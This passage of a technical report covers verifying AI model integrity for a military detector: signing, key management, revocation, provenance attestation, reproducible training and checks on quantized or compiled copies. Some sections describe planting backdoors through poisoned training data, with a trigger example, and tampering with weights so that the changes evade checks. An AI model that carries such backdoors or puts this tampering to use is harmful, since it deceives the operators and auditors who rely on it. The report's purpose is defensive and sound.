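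NVIDIA's catalogue includes a signed copy of Llama 3.1, a model that Meta trained. Users check it with NVIDIA's certificate, so a pass identifies the copy as NVIDIA's but does not establish that Meta released the same bytes. NVIDIA signs models just before publication, so the signature would not reveal a change that an insider made between the end of training and signing. CoSAI advises producers to sign as early as possible and again on publication.

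### Three ways to manage the keys

The OpenSSF format works with several kinds of key management, and the choice matters most on a classified or disconnected network.

In the simplest arrangement, the supplier generates and keeps a key pair and gives the customer the public key. The customer can verify models without a network connection, which suits a classified site with one or two suppliers. But a bare key has no owner's name, expiry date or built-in way to withdraw it, so a supplier that loses control of the key has to contact every customer. The supplier can reduce the risk by keeping the private key in a hardware device that signs data without releasing the key, which the signing tool supports.

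A certificate hierarchy makes it easier to replace keys. The organisation keeps its root key offline and uses it only to certify a few authorities, which certify the people or machines that sign models. Customers install the root certificate once. If a signer leaves, the authority certifies a replacement and customers don't have to do anything. The hierarchy also works on a disconnected network, which can have its own root, but someone has to bring in updates on revoked certificates.

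Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids long-lived signing keys. Google, which helped to develop the model-signing tool, recommends Sigstore as the default because the average developer does not want to manage keys and replace them after a theft. The developer logs in with an existing account, such as a Google or GitHub account. The signing program creates a new key pair, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links the public key to the account. The program signs the manifest, records the event in a public log and discards the private key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that recipients can still verify the model after the certificate expires, because the bundle includes proof that the signature is in the log.

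The log is a Merkle tree, so proving that an entry is among a billion others takes about 30 digests, or 960 bytes. If the log's operator altered or deleted an old entry, the new root would be inconsistent with earlier ones, and anyone who had kept an earlier root could detect the change.

Google's announcement overstates the transparency log's protection by claiming that it ensures every user gets the same model. That guarantee depends on people comparing the log's root hashes and reading its entries. An intruder who takes over a developer's account can still sign a harmful model, and the log only makes the signing visible. The manual for the signing tool, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), therefore advises signers to watch the log for unexpected uses of their identity.

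Computers on a classified network cannot use Sigstore's public service to sign models, because they cannot reach the login page, the certificate authority or the log. A public log entry would also reveal the signer's identity, the time of signing and the model's digest. An observer might infer from a run of entries by one contractor that a new release is close, even though the weights stay secret. Verification is easier, because an isolated computer can check a publicly signed model if someone has brought in Sigstore's trusted keys along with the bundle. But it cannot see later log entries, so a warning about a stolen account has to arrive by other means.

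An organisation can also run its own private Sigstore. *Model Transparency*, securesign's manual for a variant of the tool, describes how a user installs a root file once and then receives key changes automatically through The Update Framework (TUF). The user can instead fix the trusted keys in a configuration file, which is more practical if the network rarely changes. A private log has fewer readers than a public one, and those readers may be the administrators who could misuse the service, so a separate team should monitor it.

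The certificate hierarchy looks like the best fit for models that a contractor delivers to an isolated site. A private Sigstore makes more sense for a large organisation that trains and signs many models inside its own network.

### Stolen keys and revocation

In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ stole two of NVIDIA's code-signing certificates with their private keys and published them. Criminals soon used them to sign malware. Both certificates had already expired, but Windows would still load drivers signed with them. Someone who stole a model supplier's private key could likewise sign an altered detector, and it would pass every check in the table above.

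The remedy is for the certificate authority to revoke the certificate by adding it to a signed list of withdrawn certificates. Recipients then stop accepting it, but only if their software reads the list. The example commands that NVIDIA and OpenSSF publish for verification with certificates take the model, the signature and the certificate chain but no revocation list, so a buyer should specify the revocation check separately.

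Timing complicates revocation. Suppose a thief copies a key on 10 June and the supplier notices on 1 July. Models signed in May are still genuine, but the thief can set a computer's clock back and produce a signature dated May. A timestamp from an independent service solves this, because the thief cannot obtain one for a past date. Without timestamps, the supplier has to withdraw everything the key signed, compare the digests with its own records and sign the genuine models again.

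On a disconnected network, the list is only as recent as the last delivery. If an airfield receives updates once a month, it might accept the thief's model for up to a month after revocation. The operator could refuse to run any model when the list is more than, say, 35 days old, but then a late delivery would leave the airfield without a working detector. The programme office should decide which risk it prefers before it fields the system.

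Sigstore's certificates expire so quickly that revoking them is of little use, and the private keys no longer exist, so an attacker would target the developer's account instead. If the account is stolen, customers have to add a rule to their policy that rejects signatures the account made during the affected period.

Some attacks don't involve stealing a key. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders inserted their code into the company's build system, and SolarWinds then signed the infected update itself. CoSAI incorrectly cites this attack as an example of a leaked signing key. Revoking a key would not have exposed the inserted code. Detecting it requires evidence about how the supplier produced the files.

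### Rollback to an older model

A signature stays valid after the model becomes obsolete. Suppose version 1 of the detector fails to recognise trucks in snow, and the supplier corrects this in version 2. An intruder who wants the trucks to go unnoticed can reinstall version 1 with its original bundle. Verification will pass because the digests match and the supplier did sign that version.

An auditor would catch this by comparing the model with the version in the approved description, but between audits the device has to detect it. One method is to include a version number in the signed data and have the device store the highest number it has accepted, so that it can reject anything lower. If the operator needs to go back to an old version, the supplier can sign the old files again under a higher number.

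The OpenSSF format does not yet do this by default. The June 2025 specification reserves a section for extra fields but lists support for them as future work, and NVIDIA gives the version as an example of a field that could go there. TUF, the system that distributes keys for private Sigstore instances, does include version numbers and expiry dates in its signed records. But Sigstore uses TUF to protect its own list of trusted keys, so an old model signed with a key on that list would still pass verification.

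### The move to quantum-resistant signatures

A large enough quantum computer could work out a private key from an RSA or elliptic-curve public key and use it to forge signatures. Nobody is known to have built one. Equipment can stay in service for decades, though, and some devices have the public key for checking updates built into them permanently. The US government has therefore set deadlines for replacing these methods:

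| Date | Systems | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New acquisitions for national security systems | Use quantum-resistant algorithms |
| 31 December 2030 | All Department of War systems | Support quantum-resistant cryptography or leave service |
| 31 December 2031 | All Department of War systems | Use it, unless otherwise noted |
| 31 December 2031 | Civilian high-value and high-impact systems | Use it for digital signatures |

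The 2027 rule comes from CNSA 2.0, the National Security Agency's list of approved algorithms. The Department of War's *DoW PQC Strategy* sets its own two dates, and the June 2026 executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* sets the civilian date. The 2027 rule has exceptions. *The 2027 Procurement Gate* quotes guidance under which products already validated against certain NSA-backed security profiles stay approved until that validation expires.

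The NSA approves ML-DSA-87, a method based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), for signatures of any kind. Its signatures are 4,627 bytes long, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve method, but the difference is negligible for a model of many gigabytes. The agency also allows LMS and XMSS, whose security depends only on hash functions, for signing software and firmware. It specifies SHA-384 or SHA-512 for general hashing, so a manifest of SHA-256 digests would not comply.

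An LMS private key is a large set of one-time keys. The signer must never use the same one twice, because a second use can let an attacker forge signatures. Restoring a signing computer from a backup could cause such reuse. Partly for this reason, Sigstore (2025) described LMS and XMSS as superseded and no longer recommended. But the NSA still approves them, and Stern (2026) listed both for software and firmware in a March presentation of the agency's plans. A supplier that signs a few models a year in a dedicated hardware device could manage the one-time keys without much trouble.

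The choice became more important in late November 2026, when Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some lattice problems of the kind ML-DSA relies on. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers found that, against the current standards, the attack needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks that were already impractical. The concern is that larger keys would add less security than people had thought, and CIRG expects the attack to improve. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, likewise concludes that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography.

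CIRG recommends continuing the transition and combining methods based on different mathematics. On 2 December, the NSA issued an advisory urging organisations to move faster (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Signing models is one of the easier cases. A supplier could sign the manifest with both ML-DSA-87 and LMS, each in its own bundle, and the customer could require both to pass.

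The existing tools are not ready for this. The manual for version 1.1.1 of the model-signing tool (October 2025) lists only elliptic-curve keys, including for hardware devices. Sigstore's services also use one elliptic-curve method with SHA-256 almost everywhere. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) reports that operators of private instances can now restrict which algorithms they accept, and that the company has implemented LMS and ML-DSA. A contractor delivering a model for a new national security system in January 2027 would still have to connect these parts or use a different signing product.

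### How many models have signatures

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in the NGC catalogue, and it describes itself as the first major model hub to do so. IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore under a company identity, although IBM's *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental and warns of breaking changes.

The largest public collections are further behind. When the signing tool launched in April 2025, Google said it planned to build the tool into the upload process of model hubs, and Sigstore named Kaggle and Hugging Face as suitable hubs. Neither announcement included a date or a target. Nobody appears to have published how many models on either hub are signed, or how many users verify what they download.

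The best 2026 evidence on verification is qualitative. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how data centres load models, reports that some publishers sign their models, but that checking signatures during download "remains manual". The closest thing it found to an automatic check is an add-on, shipped by Red Hat, that verifies a model before the serving software starts. The add-on covers only workloads that administrators have labelled, so a model in an unlabelled workload starts unchecked.

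## Recording and attesting how a model was trained

If an employee of the contractor replaces the detector's weights file with one trained on altered photographs before the contractor signs the release, every check on the signature and the digests will still pass. To detect the swap, an auditor needs evidence that ties the files to a particular training run. CoSAI distinguishes an integrity claim, which gives a model's digest, from a provenance claim, which adds that someone made the model "by following process P with inputs I". A signed provenance claim is called a provenance attestation.

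### What the record of a training run contains

The usual layout combines two open projects. in-toto supplies the outer statement, as it does for the model-signing tool's manifests. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines what a claim about provenance should contain. SLSA designed its fields for compiled software, but they fit a training run reasonably well. A record for the detector could look like this:

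| Entry | Example for the detector | What an auditor does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset digests | Merkle root of 200,000 labelled photographs | Compares it with the approved dataset |
| Code version | Identifier of one exact version of the training program | Confirms that the contractor approved that version |
| Settings | Step size, number of passes through the photographs, random seed | Compares them with the training plan |
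| Starting weights | Digest of a public image model that the contractor trained further | Looks for that model's own record |
| Machine environment | Digest of the operating system and libraries, type and number of GPUs | Uses it to repeat the run |
| Platform and times | The contractor's training service, with start and finish | Checks them against the project's records |
| Output digest | Digest of the finished weights file | Compares it with the manifest |
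| Signer | The training service's key | Checks it against the list of accepted signers |

The Friday swap would fail on the output digest, because no approved run produced the substituted file.

The record may be incomplete because SLSA requires only a "best effort" list of inputs, even at its highest level. If a training script downloads an extra folder of photographs halfway through, the record may not show it. The record may also omit the type of GPU, which anyone repeating the run needs to know, because it would probably count as one of the platform's internal settings, which SLSA makes optional. The auditor also has to trust the platform, including its hardware and operators. Under SLSA, recipients should accept only particular pairs of signer and platform, so that a signature made with one service's key is not accepted for a run on another.

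In September 2025, CoSAI listed signed provenance as a goal for future releases of the OpenSSF model-signing tool. A contractor may therefore need separate software to produce the record.

### What each SLSA level would require of a training pipeline

SLSA's *Tracks* gives 1.2 as the current version of the SLSA specification. Its *Build* page grades how a supplier produces software on a scale from L0 to L3. L0 has no requirements, and a team that trains on a workstation and keeps notes in a spreadsheet is at that level.

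At L1, the pipeline has to generate a provenance record automatically. The record needs no signature, so an engineer could rewrite it in a text editor. It still catches honest mistakes, such as shipping the weights from last week's experiment.

At L2, training moves to a hosted platform that creates and signs the record itself. If an employee replaces the weights after training, the new weights won't match the record. SLSA warns that deliberately forging a record at this level may still be easy.

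L3 is harder for a training team. The platform must stop runs from influencing one another and keep the signing key away from any step that users define. In training, that step is the training script, which may run for weeks. Teams often share preprocessed data between runs and restart failed runs from saved weights, and at L3 they would have to declare both as inputs. The record of settings that users control must also be complete, so an engineer who lowers the learning rate partway through a run has to do it through a channel that the platform records.

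L3 protects against insiders, stolen credentials and other users of the same platform. Intruders who control the platform itself, as in the SolarWinds attack, can still attach a genuine signature to a false record.

### How reproducible builds check ordinary software

With ordinary software, an outsider can check the built file without trusting the build platform. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source code and tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. If intruders have tampered with the supplier's build server, an independent rebuild will have a different digest from the supplier's file. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) names Debian, Tails and NixOS among the projects that have put substantial work into reproducible builds.

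Most of the obstacles to rebuilding a program identically are mundane. A compiler may write the current time or a folder name into the program, or process files in whatever order the disk returns them. Developers have removed these differences one by one, and Debian's test system has for years rebuilt more than 90% of the packages in recent releases identically. The 1992 audit procedure relied on the same kind of comparison.

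### Why a second training run gives different weights

Training is much harder to repeat exactly, mainly because of rounding. Between 2,048 and 4,096, the half-precision format can represent only even numbers, so 2,049 rounds back to 2,048. The result of a sum then depends on the order of the additions:

*(2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048*  but  *2048 + (1 + 1) = 2050*

A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of small processing units and often adds the partial results in the order they arrive. *FoldAttention* (2026) describes how this affects attention, the operation a language model uses to relate each word to the others. Many groups of units contribute to each gradient (the rates of change used to adjust the weights), and the order in which their results arrive determines the gradient's exact bits. If the training is repeated, later updates therefore start from slightly different weights, and the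 differences accumulate over thousands of updates.

Programmers can force a fixed order, but the units then have to wait for one another. *DASH* (2026) reports that this reduces the speed at which FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention program, computes gradients by up to 37.9%. *FoldAttention* reports a reduction of up to 25% for FlashAttention-4, the successor to FlashAttention-3. *DASH* reorders the work to make the fixed-order calculation up to 1.28 times as fast. Attention is only one part of training, so the whole run slows down by less than these percentages.

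A fixed order on one machine does not guarantee the same result on another. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists several further causes of mismatches. Some chips round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice. Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, but NVIDIA's do not by default. Different chips draw different random numbers from the same seed. The order of the training examples can also change with the number of GPUs.

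Exact repetition is nevertheless possible under controlled conditions. Hatta cites earlier work that reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that Google DeepMind trained Gemini 1 on "fully deterministic" infrastructure. If the contractor can train the detector overnight on one workstation, an auditor with the same type of GPU and library versions could realistically repeat the run and compare digests. The buyer would have to ask for deterministic settings before training starts. A full repeat would cost too much for a model that took months to train on thousands of GPUs.

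### Checking a large run one update at a time

An auditor can check part of a large run instead. In September 2026 the company Gensyn released Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights, along with its training data, code and saved weights from every 100th update. Donaghy and colleagues trained it with RepOps, a library that *Verde* (2025) described. RepOps performs every operation in the same order and with the same rounding on all supported hardware. Where chips differ, it matches the least capable one.

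The trainers also published a digest of the model's state after each of the 80,957 updates. To check an update, an auditor's computer repeats in sequence the work that 48 GPUs did in parallel, then compares its digest with the published one. The whole run took almost a month on those GPUs, so the plan is to divide the updates among many auditors. Together they would have to check every update to rule out tampering, since a dishonest trainer could substitute the weights in a single unchecked update.

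Donaghy and colleagues estimate that reproducible training takes about five times as long as optimised training, excluding hashing. With a digest at every update, as in the actual run, their measurements imply a factor of about 6.7 on 48 GPUs. They also saved time by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, while the comparison run used 16 bits. At 16 bits, RepOps was 8.8 times slower even without hashing. Because reproducible training is expensive, they trained Open-1B on a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a similar open model. Open-1B averaged 25.4 across a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo. RepOps is also proprietary, so auditors have to check Gensyn's work using the company's own software. An independent implementation would make the check more convincing.

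*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a scheme in which the trainer does most of the checking. A program running alongside training keeps a signed chain of records, one per update. Each record contains digests of the data and of the optimiser's state (the running averages that training uses to size its steps), plus fingerprints of the weights before and after the update. Each fingerprint combines the weights in fixed, randomly chosen proportions, which is quick enough to do at every update. The program then replays about 1% of the updates, chosen at random, to confirm that the declared data and code produce the recorded result. For a model with 2 billion weights on two GPUs, this increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

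If each update has a 1% chance of a replay, the chance that *k* false updates all escape is

*0.99ᵏ*

Replay would miss a single false update 99% of the time. The chance of missing every false update falls to 37% if there are 100 of them, and to under 1% if there are 500. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of any data tampering large enough to poison a model, but their simulated attacks spread the tampering evenly over the run, which makes it easier to catch.

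The fast version also assumes that the trainer cannot break into the checking program, which runs on the trainer's own computer and hides its signing key in scrambled code. Cryptographers have broken many earlier schemes of this type. That risk may be acceptable for a research leaderboard, one of the uses Liu and Sharma propose, but the fast version is a weak basis for accepting a military system from a supplier with something to hide.

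Another approach leaves the training software unchanged. *Hawkeye* (2026) exactly reproduces the matrix multiplications of NVIDIA GPUs on a CPU, if the auditor knows which GPU the trainer used. This avoids slowing down training but makes the auditor's replays slower. Matrix multiplication is most of the work in training, but a complete check would also have to reproduce the other operations and the order of communication between GPUs.

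### Training inside a trusted execution environment

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that the computer's owner cannot read or alter through the operating system. When software starts inside it, the processor hashes the software and signs the digest with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. The evidence about which training program ran therefore comes from the hardware instead of the platform's operator. The auditor still needs to find out what the program with that digest does, ideally by rebuilding it from source code.

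In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a system that attests to most of the entries in the table above. It runs on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU, and signs digests of the training data, settings, architecture, tokenizer and finished model, together with the GPU's attestation.

The data were the awkward part. Large datasets stay on an ordinary disk, where the owner could change a record after the system had hashed it. Their system therefore hashes each record *d* as training reads it, together with its position in the dataset, and multiplies the results:

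*digest = h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … mod q*

Here *q* is a large prime number. The product is the same whatever order training reads the records in, but it changes if the disk returns the wrong record for a position. This method added 24 minutes to a training run of nearly seven hours for GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. When the whole dataset fitted in protected memory, the system could hash it once, which added about three seconds.

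These figures compare the system with ordinary training inside the same TEE on one GPU. The TEE itself can slow training far more when several GPUs work together, because they must encrypt and check every gradient they exchange. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average with TEEs as without them, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. Sending fewer, larger messages reduced the factor for GPT-2-XL to 3.03. Chantasantitam and colleagues left attestation of training across several machines to future work.

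For machines where only the CPU has a TEE, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes keeping the model and the random numbers inside the TEE while an unprotected GPU computes the gradients. The program in the TEE then recomputes a random sample of the GPU's results.

Physical access is a bigger problem for an audit. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that newer TEEs trade resistance to physical attacks for speed, and Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude such attacks from their analysis. A contractor that trains in its own building has unlimited physical access to the machines. The attestation would be more trustworthy if the contractor trained on a cloud provider's hardware, since cheating would then also require the provider's help.

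### An internet draft for the whole lifecycle

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records, each containing the digest of the one before it. The chain runs from the Merkle root of the training documents, through the weights, any converted copy and the deployment, to each answer the deployed model gives.

The document is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. Sharif submitted it on 31 March 2026 as a candidate for the standards track, and it expires on 2 October 2026. Anyone may submit such a draft, and posting one does not imply the IETF's endorsement, so a buyer should not cite this document in a contract as a standard.

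The draft's record for the weights includes the digest of the data record and an identifier for the run, but has no field for the training code or its settings. The chain therefore shows that the signer linked these weights to these data, but gives no evidence of how the data led to the weights. SLSA's format is more useful for documenting training. The draft also relies on an elliptic-curve signature method and leaves quantum-resistant ones to later revisions, so it would not meet the 2027 rule for new national security systems.

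### Thompson's compiler and the training data

In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, gave a lecture called *Reflections on Trusting Trust* on how a compiler can plant a back door that doesn't appear in any source code. A programmer changes a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code could find this change, so the programmer adds a second one, which makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The programmer compiles this version once, installs it and restores the original source code. From then on, the clean source code produces a compromised compiler, which produces a compromised login program.

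A provenance record for that login program would be accurate. It would list clean source code and the digest of the installed compiler, and a platform at SLSA L3 could sign the record. An independent rebuild would also match if it used the same compiler. David A. Wheeler later developed a test for such a compiler, which rebuilds it with the help of an unrelated compiler and compares the results. Nobody can test training data that way, because a different dataset produces different weights even when both datasets are sound.

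Starting weights and training data can both introduce a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on a chosen trigger, into a model, much as Thompson's compiler did to the programs it compiled. Suppose someone adds to the detector's dataset a few hundred photographs in which trucks with a yellow square on the roof are labelled "bus". The detector may learn a backdoor from them. The dataset digest covers those photographs like any others. A TEE would attest that training used them, and an exact repeat of the run would produce bit-for-bit identical weights with the same backdoor.

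Sharif cites research from 2025 in which about 250 poisoned documents could compromise language models of any size tested. In Open-1B's dataset of 332 million documents, that would be about one in 1.3 million. Donaghy and colleagues are right that replaying the run can expose a backdoor that depends on undisclosed data. But they go too far when they say that an auditor can be certain which biases may be present. The auditor knows which documents the trainers used, but someone still has to find out what is wrong with them.

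Sharif's draft includes a field for the results of screening the data for poison, and the example entry reports that the screening flagged no documents. An auditor should ask what the screening could have detected.

Dataset digests become more useful once someone finds a problem. If the contractor learns two years later that a supplier tampered with the photographs it provided, the contractor can search the provenance records for the digests of that supplier's datasets and recall every model trained on those datasets.

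## When the model that runs is a converted copy of the model that was signed

A recall like that works only if the contractor can trace every fielded copy back to its training run. The training record gives the digest of the finished weights, but the file on a device often has a different digest because someone has converted the model for its hardware. The developer's signature covers the original weights but not the converted file.

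### Why devices seldom run the released weights

Released weights are often too large or too slow for a small device. Even the 14 gigabytes of a model with seven billion weights is more memory than many laptops or drones can spare. Engineers have several ways to adapt it and often use more than one:

- Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16.
- Compilation turns the network into a program for one type of chip.
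- Pruning removes weights that seem to contribute little, usually followed by some retraining to repair the damage.
- Merging adds an adapter to the base model permanently, so the device loads *W + BA* as a single block of weights.

These conversions all produce new bytes, so in a physical configuration audit (PCA) the converted file is a different item from the one the contractor tested. MIL-STD-973 would have required the contractor to identify the differences and show that they did no harm. An auditor can repeat a merge, which is simple arithmetic, but pruning with retraining is as hard to repeat as any other training run. Quantization is between the two in difficulty and has the best evidence.

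### Quantizing four weights by hand

A 4-bit code can represent 16 whole numbers, here −8 to 7. The software takes a small block of weights, chooses one scale *s* for the whole block, and stores each weight *w* as a code:

*code = round(w / s)*  and  *restored weight = s × code*

For a block of four weights and a scale of 0.10, this gives:

| Weight | Weight ÷ 0.10 | Code | Restored weight | Error |
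|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| −0.32 | −3.2 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.02 |
| 0.14 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| −0.04 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | +0.04 |

One common format stores each weight in 4 bits and adds a 16-bit scale for every 32 weights, for an average of 4.5 bits per weight. This shrinks the 14-gigabyte model to about 3.9 gigabytes.

The software usually tries several scales and keeps the one with the smallest total error. The squared errors in the table add up to 0.0036. A scale of 0.115 gives the codes 6, −3, 1 and 0, and its squared errors add up to 0.00295. The software would therefore keep 0.115, even though it no longer restores 0.70 exactly.

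But some weights matter more than others. Engineers can run the model on sample text, called calibration data, and record how strongly each weight's input is active. This produces an importance matrix, which the software uses to count errors in important weights more heavily. If the first weight counts ten times as much as the others, the total error becomes 0.0036 for the scale of 0.10 and 0.00385 for 0.115, so the software chooses 0.10 instead. The same source weights can therefore produce different converted files, depending on the calibration data. When two scales are almost tied, even a rounding difference inside the search can change which one is chosen.

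### What popular converted models record

Liu and Tsai measured how many published conversions an outsider could check by repeating them. They studied GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, an open-source program that runs language models on ordinary computers. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and excluded two that had no weights file. For one representative file from each of the other 198, they checked whether the publisher had disclosed four inputs: the full-precision weights, the version of the conversion program, any importance matrix, and the program's build environment.

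None of the 198 met this standard, partly because the GGUF format has no field for the build environment. Nineteen of the model cards named the llama.cpp release, but no card named the compiler, the type of processor it compiled for or the relevant floating-point setting.

The source material was much easier to find. The weights and any importance matrix were available for 148 repositories (75%), counting public weights in the declared base model's repository. This is an upper bound, because a publisher may have trained the base model further before converting it. Only 111 repositories included their own full-precision file.

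### The two facts missing from the model cards

A file without complete records may still be reproducible, so Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight files from bartowski, a publisher whose disclosure is better than most. The files were 4-bit and 8-bit versions of four Qwen models. Using the release, importance matrix and format named on the model cards, they reproduced only one file, the 8-bit version of the largest model.

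One missing fact was the recipe, which is the number format of each tensor. A label such as "Q4_K_M" stands for a default mix of formats, but the publisher had changed the mix for the three smaller models, keeping some tensors at 32 bits and giving others 5, 6 or 8. Anyone can read the formats from the header of the published file. Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the publisher's 23 versions of the smallest model from the label alone, but they reproduced all 23 once they copied the recipe.

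The other was a compiler setting called floating-point contraction, which lets the processor combine a multiplication and an addition and round once at the end instead of after each step. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 gives 0 if the machine rounds the product first and 0.0001 if it rounds only at the end. Such differences can determine which of two nearly tied scales is chosen. In the llama.cpp releases concerned, contraction is off by default on x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers, and on for the tested Arm processors.

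With both facts supplied, seven of the eight files matched exactly on x86 and five on Arm. Two of the three Arm failures were harmless, because blocks containing only zeros had different codes that stood for the same values. The file that failed on both was a 4-bit model made with an older llama.cpp release, which tailors its code to the machine that compiles it. Liu and Tsai tried six builds and matched at most 170 of the file's 339 tensors.

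They compared tensor digests instead of file digests because the program writes a local folder path into the header. They also started from the publisher's own 16-bit GGUF file, not the developer's original release. For one further model, they also repeated the conversion from the original release to the 16-bit file and reproduced that file exactly.

Turning contraction off everywhere removes most of the guesswork and barely affects how well the model predicts text. In a test on one 1.5-billion-weight model, it raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 10.744 to 10.750, an increase of 0.06% that is too small to distinguish from chance. Even so, the setting was not llama.cpp's default in September 2026.

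### Calibration data that nobody could recompute

The importance matrix was harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai had used the publisher's copy, and they tested whether an auditor could recreate it from the calibration text linked on the model card. They used the same text, model and release, but none of the 186 entries matched the publisher's exactly. The entries typically differed by about 0.006%, but these differences changed 141 of the converted model's 335 tensors. The publisher may have computed the matrix on a different kind of hardware, such as a GPU, which Liu and Tsai did not test.

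An auditor therefore needs the matrix, and its digest belongs in the signed record. A digest of the calibration text is also useful, because someone could choose calibration data that favour a bad result, and re-deriving the converted copy would reproduce that result.

### Why a near match is not enough

A converted file that differs only slightly from the auditor's may still have been tampered with. Two untampered builds of a 4-bit model differed in 0.22% of the weights, mostly by tiny amounts, and Liu and Tsai could usually distinguish these differences from random tampering. But a tolerance wide enough to accept all the known untampered builds they compared would also allow about two million small edits in the 1.5-billion-weight model. Liu and Tsai also changed a model's answers to two simple prompts with targeted edits that none of their statistical checks detected.

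Checking a random sample of blocks doesn't help much either. A model with seven billion weights has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 100 altered blocks, an auditor would have to check roughly 800,000 blocks. The auditor would also need the full source weights, and with those could repeat the whole conversion instead.

### What a signature on the converted file leaves open

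A signature on the converted file would show only who vouched for it. Often a company other than the developer converts the model, so neither company's signature links the two files. To have independent evidence that the copy is faithful, someone must repeat the conversion from the signed source and get the same bytes.

For that, the party that made the conversion should sign a manifest that ties the output to everything that went into it:

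| Entry | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Source | Digests of the signed weights and of any intermediate 16-bit file |
| Recipe | The number format of every tensor, and any pruning or merging |
| Calibration | Digests of the data and of the importance matrix, with access to both |
| Tool | The exact release of the conversion program |
| Environment | Compiler, floating-point settings and processor type |
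| Other parts | Tokenizer, templates, label map and other settings |
| Output | Digests of the converted file and of each tensor |

Existing formats such as SLSA's can record most of this, but they don't require it. The August 2026 revision of Sharif's internet draft includes a digest of the conversion tool. The digest identifies the program, but an auditor with a different processor can't learn from it how to build an equivalent one.

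The auditor repeats the conversion on a separate machine and compares the tensor digests. If the contractor used a deterministic build, any mismatch counts as a discrepancy. The comparison checks only the conversion, so it can miss an attack in which someone prepares weights so that harmful behaviour appears only after an honest conversion.

### Compiled engines for embedded hardware

The detector on an aircraft would probably run as a compiled engine, which is harder to re-derive than a GGUF file. TensorRT, NVIDIA's compiler for its own GPUs, removes unused layers, fuses neighbouring ones, chooses a kernel (a small GPU program) for each remaining operation, and saves the result as an engine file. According to NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works*, an engine is guaranteed by default to work only with the operating system, processor architecture, GPU model and TensorRT version used to build it.

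TensorRT chooses kernels by timing the alternatives on the actual chip. When two kernels are about equally fast, background activity can affect which one TensorRT picks, and the two may add numbers in a different order. NVIDIA's *Precision Control* therefore warns that engines from repeated builds typically don't return bit-identical results.

Shafi, Pandit and colleagues, in *Repercussions of Using DNN Compilers on Edge GPUs*, measured the effect on Jetson Xavier boards, an earlier generation of NVIDIA's embedded computers. They built three engines from each of several image models and gave them the same pictures. Overall accuracy barely changed, but pairs of engines disagreed on up to about 0.8% of predictions. Engines that kept full 32-bit precision disagreed too, so quantization was not the only cause. For one model, the engines' probabilities differed by only 0.001 to 0.007 where their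 answers differed, which is enough to move one of the detector's boxes across its threshold.

When Shafi and colleagues saved the list of chosen kernels and reused it for later builds, the mismatches disappeared in all four cases they tested. Current versions of TensorRT have a similar feature, the editable timing cache, which an auditor should ask for along with the build log. Since version 11.0, the number format of every tensor must also be specified in the model, so the compiler no longer chooses it. NVIDIA describes the cache as a way to fix the choice of kernels but does not promise an identical engine file, so an auditor may have to compare the lists of kernels and the engines' outputs instead of the digests.

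The simplest arrangement is for the contractor to build one engine on a reference unit, test it, sign it and install it on every identical unit. If each unit compiles its own engine, every aircraft may run a different version of the detector. The recipient also has to check the signature and digest before loading the engine. NVIDIA warns that loading an untrusted engine amounts to running an untrusted program without a sandbox.

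When exact re-derivation fails, an auditor can still estimate how often the engine and its source model disagree. The test needs no labelled photographs, because it compares the two models with each other and not with the right answer, but it does need many inputs. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProCerDCL* that if the true rate is 1%, a test of 100 random inputs will show no disagreement 37% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.1%, an auditor would need about 3,000 random inputs with no disagreements.

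The *ProCerDCL* method stops sampling as soon as it has enough evidence and can report an inconclusive result. Li and colleagues applied it to models compiled with TensorRT and TorchInductor, another compiler. Of 840 checks against a limit of 0.1%, 817 passed, 19 were inconclusive and 4 failed. Each check covered small random changes to one input, so these results don't measure how often the compiled models would disagree on new photographs. For the detector, the auditor should draw the sample from images like those it will process in service.

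### Testing the converted model again

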